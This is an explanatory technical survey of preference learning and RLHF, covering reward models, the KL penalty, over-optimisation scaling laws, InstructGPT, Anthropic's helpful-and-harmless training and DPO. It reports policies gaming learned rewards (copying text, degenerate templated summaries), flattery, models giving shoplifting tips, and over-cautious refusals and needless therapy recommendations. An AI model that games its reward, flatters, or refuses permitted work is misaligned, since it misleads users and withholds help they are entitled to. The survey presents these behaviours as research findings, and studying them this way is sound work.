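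Their method uses an ensemble of five reward models and makes its predictions less confident where the models disagree. Each clip has a mean total reward μ and a spread s, and

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. If the means differ by 1 and the combined spread is 1, the predicted probability is 84%. Doubling the spread lowers it to 69%. The method also adds a bonus to the reward wherever the models disagree, which sends the policy towards unfamiliar manoeuvres. This is the opposite of the pessimism common in offline reinforcement learning, and it is affordable because a crash in the simulator does no damage.

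The team first tested the method with synthetic comparisons based on a hand-written reward. The table gives the best score on that reward, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Score | Share of the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written reward used directly | 432 ± 191 | 100% |
| New method, 1,000 synthetic comparisons | 382 ± 81 | 88.4% |
| Earlier preference method, 1,000 synthetic comparisons | 239 ± 158 | 55.2% |

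The hand-written reward is a doubtful standard for comparison. Excluding ties, it agreed with the human rater on only 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%), compared with about half expected by chance. The rater had also written the reward, so unfamiliarity with the goal cannot explain the disagreement. Merk and colleagues attribute it to qualities such as smoothness and timing that are hard to put into a formula. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency, since nobody measured how often the rater would give the same answer twice, and the program deliberately selected some pairs on which its reward models disagreed.

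The policy trained on human answers flew the loops on the real drone without further training. The policies from all three methods in the table did too, so the flights do not show which method is best. The team also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight from human comparisons alone, with no hand-written reward.

Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, worked with a real robot arm. In one task, the arm had to move toast to a plate with a spatula. One attempt might use the spatula but drop the toast, while another delivers the toast with the robot's bare fingers, which is unhygienic. Raters give inconsistent answers when asked which attempt is better overall, so the researchers let them name their own criteria, such as speed or care, and compare the attempts on each. For the toast task, raters made 1,477 judgements under 41 labels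 across 295 pairs of attempts.

This approach beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points across four tasks on the real arm. Torne and colleagues kept the criteria separate in the policy as well. The policy takes a target score for each criterion as input, so a user can change the balance between speed and care after training.

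## Summaries of online posts: what happens when a learned reward is pushed too far

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method from the Atari experiments to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They started with a version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and first trained it to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. This took only 5,000 human comparisons, after which raters preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time.

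Summarising was harder. The researchers used news articles and posts from Reddit, a discussion site where people often end a long post with their own short summary. For each kind of text they collected about 60,000 judgements from raters at the data company Scale AI. A rater read the text and picked the best of four summaries, which spread the effort of reading over more options. The reward model's loss assumed that

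P(rater picks summary i) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄)),

where exp(r) means e to the power r. With two options instead of four, this is the Bradley-Terry model. As in the Atari work, the team kept collecting judgements while the policy trained, and it retrained the reward model 19 times along the way.

### A model that learned to copy

The table shows how often raters preferred the trained model's summary to an alternative.

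| Alternative | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first few sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model's summaries beat human-written ones 96% of the time but lost to the opening sentences of the post. Ziegler and colleagues found that the model was mostly copying. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, although it skipped greetings and other preamble.

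One advantage of copying is that a sentence taken from a post usually remains true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and found that 26 from the trained model were accurate, compared with 8 from the model that imitated human summaries. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying. But accuracy cannot explain why raters also preferred a post's opening sentences to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some raters looked for copied text because it was a fast way to check a summary. When choosing the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, a rater and a researcher agreed only 38% of the time, while two researchers agreed 61% of the time. Agreement by chance would be 25%.

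The reward model had therefore learned, roughly as intended, what raters would choose, but their choices differed from what the researchers wanted. Similarly, ChatGPT was later rewarded for flattery because users approved of it. Collecting answers continuously made the problem worse, because by the time anyone identified a careless rater, some of that rater's answers had already been used in training.

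### The KL penalty

Ziegler and colleagues also had to stop the policy from drifting into text that the reward model had never scored. They subtracted a cost from the reward whenever the policy made a reply more likely than the original model did:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here x is the prompt, y the reply, r the reward model's score, π the policy in training and ρ the reference policy, which is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Making a reply ten times as likely as it was under ρ lowers its reward by 2.3β.

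Averaged over the policy's replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Its unit is the nat. For a given prompt, training therefore maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, ρ).

The best possible policy has a simple form. Define

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all replies and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

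r(y) = β log(π*(y) / ρ(y)) + β log Z.

Substituting this for r(y) in the objective leaves

β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

The policy in training does not affect the first term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. (*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the equation for r(y) to train a policy without a separate reward model.)

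The optimum multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. In the table's example, the reference policy gives replies A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β at 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the products are 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74. Dividing these by their total of 1.98 gives the second row. The last column is for the case where the reward model scores A and B correctly but overrates C, whose true reward is 0.

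| Policy | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Average reward | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| β = 1 | 35.3% | 27.4% | 37.3% | 0.34 | 1.02 | 0.27 |
| β = 0.5 | 9.2% | 19.3% | 71.5% | 1.21 | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 2.30 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

As the penalty weakens, the average reward keeps rising. Real quality rises at first, because the policy moves away from A towards B, but then falls as C replaces everything else, an effect called over-optimisation. A reply that the reference policy never gives stays at zero probability whatever its reward. A mistaken score for such a reply therefore does no harm, but the policy also can't learn to give it if it is good.

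The penalty keeps the text fluent even when the reward is wrong. In one of the team's runs, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward overnight, while training still held the model close to natural language. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent.

### Better raters, better summaries

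In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to improve the human judgements. They collected comparisons in large batches and retrained between batches, which left time to check the raters' work. They paid raters by the hour, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. Before seeing the original post, a rater had to write down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. On a test sample, raters agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because chance agreement is 50% for pairs, but raters now agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

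The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. These summaries included ones by the original posters, by models that imitated those posters and by earlier versions of the policy. The team trained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Each started from a model that had learned to imitate the posters' summaries, which also served as the reference policy.

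Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did even better, partly because it wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, raters preferred its summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time. It also summarised news articles well without any training on news.

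These results do not show that comparisons are a better use of raters' time than demonstrations. Raters spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and the team could not afford to pay people to spend as long writing high-quality summaries for an imitation model to learn from. The imitation model learned instead from the posters' summaries, which were of mixed quality.

### Past the peak

Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimise policies against a reward model. Using an earlier version with 1.3 billion parameters, they trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with those written by the posters. At first, the reward model's predicted preference for the policies' summaries and the raters' actual preference rose together. With more optimisation, the predicted preference kept rising while the actual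 preference fell, and eventually the two were negatively correlated.

One of the most heavily optimised policies summarised a post by someone who wanted to learn gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of other posts followed the same template: someone stubbornly refusing something, a run of question marks, a complaint about negative effects, a swear word and a plea for help. They still gave the rough gist of each post. This policy was about 250 nats from the reference policy, compared with 18 and 14 for the team's two final policies.

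Reward models have biases that a policy can exploit in this way. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger final reward model scored the improved version higher only about two-thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

The researchers also optimised summaries for ROUGE, a standard hand-written formula that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. Quality again stopped improving, peaking sooner than with the learned reward and at a much lower level.

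### A reward model in place of people

Measuring such curves precisely would take an enormous number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies to general instructions. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and then trained policies on the proxies' scores. They could easily check the gold score at any point.

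They optimised either by reinforcement learning, with the KL penalty switched off in most runs, or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling does not train the policy, and its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score closely followed

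best-of-n: d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d).

The constants a and b come from fitting the data, and b is unrelated to the penalty strength β. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial, without deriving them, but the best-of-n formula also predicted results beyond the data used to choose it. They chose it using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results up to 60,000.

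The constant a describes the early gains and b the later decline. In reinforcement learning, a hardly depended on the size of the reward model, while b shrank steadily as the reward model grew. The gold score peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and it equals b × d there, so small changes in b matter a lot. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is 1.36, at 7.4 nats. Lowering b to 0.4 raises the peak to 1.79 and moves it to 20 nats.

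More data also helped, although a and b changed less regularly with it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times gave no improvement, but using four times as many comparisons improved the result substantially. A larger policy started from a higher score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

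Policies trained with different KL penalties had the same gold score whenever they had moved the same distance from the start. This widely used penalty had an effect similar to stopping the run early. It made training settle sooner but did not lead the policy towards better replies. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

They attribute the curves to two kinds of error. The first is random noise, which means that part of a high proxy score is luck. If the proxy equals real quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average, only half a point of quality. This noise slows progress but never reverses it. Quality falls only if the proxy also makes the second kind of error, which is misjudging unfamiliar replies in particular. For example, a reward model trained on short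 answers may have learned that longer is better, and it will keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping.

The gold model is a convenient stand-in for the truth, but its scores are sometimes strange. When the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the reply the proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored much higher but the gold model scored at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, above the correct answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. The copied summaries of 2019 were an example of that gap, so a larger reward model would have rewarded copying just as reliably.

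### How far the data can carry a policy

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that dropping the separate reward model, one way to avoid training a policy on bad scores, does not prevent overoptimization. For methods that train directly on preference pairs, the share of replies that GPT-4 judged better also rose and then fell, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted this pattern well. Correcting for length did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse.

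In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the rule for data that Gao and colleagues had not found. They proved that, in a simplified model, the gain in real quality cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread of quality among replies and p the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. The limit on data has an intuitive explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, so the data cannot identify anything better than the best of those. The best of n draws from a bell curve lies only about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and this grows very slowly.

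The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving further from the reference policy cannot raise that limit and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this threshold by only about 0.7 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the square root fitted clearly better only for the larger proxies. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels. It also held when they replaced best-of-n with the exp(r/β) formula, applied to 8,192 sampled replies per prompt. They used no human raters and trained no policy by reinforcement learning, so the rule still needs testing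 under the conditions in which developers would use it.

New comparisons can extend the limit set by a fixed dataset. Under Gao's formula, splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to three should help as much as going from three to nine. In the 2025 experiments on iterated RLHF, the gains leveled off after about three rounds, sooner than the formula implies. Gao and colleagues had expected the formula to fail once the rounds became too short.

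Besides making the reward more cautious with ensembles or pessimism, developers can choose which replies to compare. They often generate N replies and pair the best with one of the others, assuming that a larger N gives better data. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a larger N makes each comparison more clear-cut but leaves few comparisons between middling replies. The paper recommends a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating replies is the main expense.

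## InstructGPT: from one task to instructions in general

OpenAI's summarising models handled one task, and each new task would have needed its own comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues instead collected judgements across the range of tasks that customers gave a language model, such as writing a story, answering a question or extracting names from an article. They trained GPT-3 on all of these tasks together and called the resulting models InstructGPT. This was a turning point for preference learning because the models learned to follow instructions in general, including kinds that the raters had hardly covered.

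The team trained models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork to provide the human data.

### One prompt through three stages

Most of the prompts came from customers trying out early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. Customers seldom gave ordinary GPT-3 plain instructions, so the raters wrote prompts themselves to train the first InstructGPT model. One of these prompts defined "serendipity" as events turning out happily by chance and ended with "Use the word in a sentence."

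Asked to use the word in a sentence, the largest GPT-3 instead gave a different, wrong definition and repeated the instruction, then did both twice more.

In the first stage, raters wrote the replies they wanted to see. For this prompt, a rater wrote, "Running into Margaret and being introduced to Tom was a fortunate stroke of serendipity." The team collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and trained GPT-3 to predict them token by token, with the same loss as in pretraining. This is called supervised fine-tuning. After the first pass through the data, further passes made the model worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, but people liked its replies better, so matching the exact words of a demonstration was a poor measure of a useful reply.

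In the second stage, raters ranked between 4 and 9 model-written replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K replies contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 6 pairs for four replies and 36 for nine. Suppose the model had produced these four replies to the serendipity prompt:

- A: a sentence that uses the word correctly
- B: a definition, then a correct sentence
- C: a sentence that uses the word to mean happiness
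- D: the instruction again

A rater who ranks four replies in the order A, B, C, D prefers A to B, C and D, B to C and D, and C to D. These six comparisons overlap, since each reply appears in three of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data, fitting its training examples at the expense of new cases. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging the Bradley-Terry loss over them.

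The team trained policies of every size against a reward model with 6 billion parameters, because training one with 175 billion was sometimes unstable. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so the team shifted them to make the average score of the raters' own demonstrations zero. A positive score then meant that a reply scored higher than the average demonstration.

The third stage was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), using about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human judgements. The policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value function, predicts the score. PPO makes the tokens of a reply more likely if the score is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower. If the value function predicted 0.2 for the serendipity prompt and reply B scored 0.9, PPO would make the policy more likely to write B.

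"Proximal" refers to the small size of each change. With the team's setting, if a token had a probability of 10% when the policy wrote the reply, raising it above 12% earns no further credit. The policy then writes new replies and the cycle repeats. The team ran 500 cycles of 512 replies each. A separate KL penalty limited how far the policy could move over the whole run.

The finished 175-billion-parameter model answered the serendipity prompt with a definition and an example about a woman called Lori, who moves to a city and finds the perfect job by chance. It followed the instruction but used 55 words, compared with 14 in the rater's answer.

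### What the raters preferred

The researchers tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Raters preferred the replies of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The table gives the results for the largest InstructGPT.

| Alternative, also with 175 billion parameters | Raters preferring InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
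| GPT-3 with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions | 71% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 | 79% |

Two researchers each spent an hour trying prompts on GPT-3, and the team used the one that earned the highest reward for the second row. It closed less than half of the gap. FLAN and T0 are collections of standard language tests rewritten as instructions. They consist mostly of questions whose answers a program can check, whereas about 57% of customers' requests called for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The team also tried prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, in case the other customer prompts favoured InstructGPT, but the results hardly changed.

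InstructGPT was also more accurate on average. In tasks where the reply should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size. Raters had preferred this model to the largest GPT-3, so their preference did not guarantee that a model was truthful.

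InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic replies than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. The difference disappeared without that request, and InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be offensive. It showed no clear improvement on two tests of social bias. During training, raters had put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, and the model had learned to follow harmful instructions as well as harmless ones, such as by giving tips when asked how to shoplift without getting caught.

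The model hedged even on easy questions, probably because OpenAI had told its raters to reward humility about uncertain matters. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict the result accurately. It also accepted false premises. For example, it explained why some experts recommend eating socks after meditating. The researchers suspect that few of the training prompts contained false premises.

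InstructGPT could answer questions about computer code and write a story in French, although more than 96% of its training data was in English and very little was code. This ability was unreliable. For example, a request in Swedish produced a story mostly in English.

### The alignment tax

Training on customers' requests made the models worse at some other tasks, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. This also matters commercially, because developers may prefer a model without preference training if that training weakens other abilities too much.

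Ouyang and colleagues reduced the tax by mixing the original pretraining text into reinforcement learning. For every reply the policy wrote, they also trained it on eight passages of ordinary text, so that training maximised

average(reward − KL penalty) + c × average(log-probability of pretraining text),

where c sets the weight of the second term. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. Higher is better, but the scales differ from row to row.

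| Test | GPT-3 | Reinforcement learning alone | With pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The remedy helped less when the prompt contained no worked examples. On DROP, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the remedy raised it only to 15.2. In tests on the smallest model, using a KL penalty 100 times the usual strength instead did not restore the lost scores and sharply reduced the reward. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the policies only on replies to customers' prompts, so it does little to protect abilities those prompts don't require.

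Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported a different pattern at Anthropic. Their small models did much worse after RLHF, but those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better on tests without worked examples and equally well on tests with them. Size alone cannot explain the difference from InstructGPT, because OpenAI's largest model also did worse. The choice of tests may matter more, since Anthropic's average covered general knowledge and common sense but left out the reading and translation tests on which InstructGPT's scores fell most.

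The alignment tax has persisted in later models. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI said that RLHF lowers exam scores unless developers actively prevent it, as *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) notes. The 2025 paper found that models trained to reason at length recalled structured knowledge better than their base models, so the effect depends on the kind of training and the task. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) still finds losses in general knowledge, reasoning, code and mathematics, and reduces them by training on a selected part of the preference data.

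### Whose intentions the model learned

OpenAI wanted InstructGPT to follow the user's intentions, but the people who rated its replies were not the users. They had to guess from the prompt alone what its writer wanted. For the serendipity prompt, a child learning the word might want one simple sentence, while a teacher might want an example that makes the meaning clear from context. Raters skipped prompts whose purpose was very unclear.

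Other people shaped the data too. Researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Customers chose the prompts, and for most of the project these customers came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's own employees. Customers' interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps users on its platform as long as possible, which those users may not want.

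The raters were a small and unusual group. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). They agreed on about 73% of comparisons. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such disagreement limits how accurate any reward model can be. If raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, a model can predict an individual rater's choices at most 73% of the time. If every pair divides them to the same degree, the limit is about 84%. The team's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the raters they had learned from. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so the training data could not show which requests divided people.

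The researchers hired a second group of raters, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, to check whether the models had merely learned the first group's habits. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of the original raters and used them to predict the choices of the rest. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 69.6%.

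These tests make it unlikely that the models had just fitted individual quirks, but they are weak evidence about the wider public. The second group came from the same two companies as the first. The comparison with GPT-3 was also easy, because people with very different ideas of a good answer can agree that any answer is better than a repeated question. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) acknowledges that the tests don't show how the models would perform for broader groups, or on requests where people disagree.

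Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that agreement among raters is a sensible check when they apply the designers' judgement to new cases or give evidence about a fact, but not when they represent a population, whose members may well disagree. OpenAI's screening test favoured candidates who ranked replies as the researchers did, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement. This is a reasonable way to find people who will extend the researchers' judgement, but not to find a cross-section of users.

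Later, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) gathered feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), though young, white and educated people were still over-represented. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) found that the choice of raters, the rating scale and the way developers handle disagreement can all affect the trained model. The reward models in *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) consistently favoured the opinions of some social groups over those of others. A broader sample cannot help where people have no settled view, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers come from raters who had no preference until asked.

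### Why text suited the method

Much of InstructGPT's success came from conditions that few other applications share. The most important was a pretrained model that already had most of the necessary abilities. GPT-3 could write a sentence containing "serendipity" but often did something else when asked to. OpenAI describes the training as a way to "unlock" such abilities. For the largest InstructGPT model, this training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. The simulated robots of 2017, by contrast, had to learn how to move as well as which movements people liked.

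In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how little information such an adaptation can take. They looked for the shortest program that, given a pretrained model, reaches a chosen score on a task. The program may contain training examples, changes to the model's parameters or a prompt. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, and for some of these tasks 151 kilobytes was enough for a strong score. But getting the best performance out of a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes or gigabytes.

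Comparisons were also easy to obtain. A language model can easily write nine replies to the same prompt. Half of the prompts in the ranking data were no longer than 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. A rater could usually read a prompt and all its replies within minutes and compare them from the text alone, unless facts needed checking.

Each episode ended after a single reply, so the algorithm never had to trace a later harm back to one of many earlier decisions, and it needed no discount factor.

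The policy wrote about 256,000 replies during reinforcement learning. Nobody acted on them, so a bad reply wasted only a little computing time. Mistakes after release could do harm, so OpenAI also reviewed customers' applications and provided filters for unsafe text.

### An assistant that is helpful and harmless

Ouyang and colleagues had left training models to refuse harmful requests for later work. Bai's team at Anthropic trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together, using conversations instead of single prompts. At each turn, a rater saw two replies and chose one, and the conversation continued from there. Some raters asked for ordinary help and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful reply. The first round of collection produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for red-teaming.

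The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected raters by the quality of their writing instead of their agreement with the researchers, and the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time. The largest reward model's choices matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the raters' choices did, probably because training on many people's choices averages out individual errors. The researchers told raters that lying is not helpful, but raters seldom checked facts and often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work.

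Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting choices about the other, because complying with a dangerous request looks helpful and refusing a harmless one looks safe. Training on both kinds of data largely solved this for the reward model, especially at larger sizes.

The policy was harder to balance. Early versions recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Refusals score highly on harmlessness and are easy to learn, so the policy over-optimised for harmlessness while it still had much to learn about being helpful. The data collection made this worse because red-teaming raters always picked the more harmful reply. Conversations therefore moved steadily towards bad behaviour, and the policy had few examples of good responses to harmful requests, such as explaining the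 danger or talking the user out of it. The team partly corrected the balance by using more helpfulness prompts, and advised others to have red-teaming raters choose the best reply.

Bai and colleagues also updated their models roughly every week for about five weeks, so that raters compared replies from steadily better policies. To test whether this helped, they trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons, one on only the first round of data and the other on a mixture that included the later rounds. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. But better replies were harder to tell apart. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices correctly in the first round of data and 67% in the last.

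### The step to ChatGPT

InstructGPT models became the default on OpenAI's paid service in January 2022, in versions trained by a slightly different method. A later model in the family, text-davinci-002, learned from demonstrations and highly rated model replies, without reinforcement learning, according to a Scale AI post quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used full RLHF and came out at the end of November, just before ChatGPT.

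In its announcement of ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said it had trained the model with the same methods as InstructGPT, with changes to the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with access to suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it converted into dialogues. For the rankings, it picked a model-written message from a real conversation, generated several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It then ran PPO and repeated the process several times.

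OpenAI illustrated the difference between InstructGPT and ChatGPT with a question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506, then described what might have surprised him if he had come in 2015. ChatGPT handled the false premise better, but the example doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the dialogue data, because ChatGPT also started from a newer pretrained model.

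ChatGPT was often wordy, which OpenAI attributed partly to over-optimisation and partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. It also gave plausible but false answers. There was no source of truth to check them against during reinforcement learning, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly.

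## Direct preference optimisation and how language models are trained since

OpenAI's method for InstructGPT and ChatGPT takes a lot of memory and computation. During reinforcement learning, developers keep four networks in memory (the policy, its frozen reference copy, the reward model and the value function), and the policy has to write new replies throughout. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University showed in 2023 that the same comparisons can train the policy directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Developers have since let models make many of the comparisons and added rewards that a program can check.

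### Deriving the loss

The derivation starts from the equation that links the reward of a reply y to the best policy under the KL penalty:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / ρ(y)) + β log Z,

where π* is the best policy, ρ the reference policy, β the strength of the penalty and Z the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In practice nobody can calculate Z, because it runs over every reply the model could write.

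The Bradley-Terry model does not need it, because only the difference between two rewards matters and two replies to the same prompt have the same Z. Subtracting B's reward from A's gives

r(A) − r(B) = β log(π*(A) / ρ(A)) + β log Z − β log(π*(B) / ρ(B)) − β log Z.

The two Z terms cancel, which leaves

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π*(A) / ρ(A)) − β log(π*(B) / ρ(B))).

Everything on the right is now a probability that a language model assigns to a known reply, which is easy to compute. Rafailov and colleagues replaced π* with π, the policy in training, and adjusted it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

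loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen) / ρ(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / ρ(rejected))).

The loss in direct preference optimisation is the loss for a reward model, with each reply's score replaced by β times the change in its log-probability since training began. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), this replacement makes the code much simpler and training more stable.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply by 5 and lowered that of the other reply by 5. The gap is 10, multiplying it by β gives 1, and σ(1) is about 73%. A rise of 5 makes the whole reply about 148 times as likely, but in a reply of 100 tokens, each token becomes about 5% more likely on average. The table compares this pair with three other cases.

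| Change for preferred reply | Change for other reply | β × gap | Predicted preference | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| +5 | −5 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| −5 | +5 | −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −5 | −15 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |

The weight determines how strongly a pair affects the next adjustment. It equals the predicted chance that a rater would pick the rejected reply, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. When the researchers removed the weight, the model's text could degenerate.

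In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO beat PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, at producing text with a chosen sentiment. It did as well or better at summarising and at single-turn dialogue.

### What DPO gives up

In the last row of the table, the preferred reply has become about 148 times less likely than it was. The loss is the same as in the second row, because it depends only on the gap and the other reply has fallen further. The lost probability has gone to replies that nobody compared. This does no harm if both replies were poor and the policy has moved to better ones, but nothing in the loss ensures this. The preferred reply can easily become less likely because two replies to one prompt often share much of their wording, so an adjustment that lowers one tends to lower the other.

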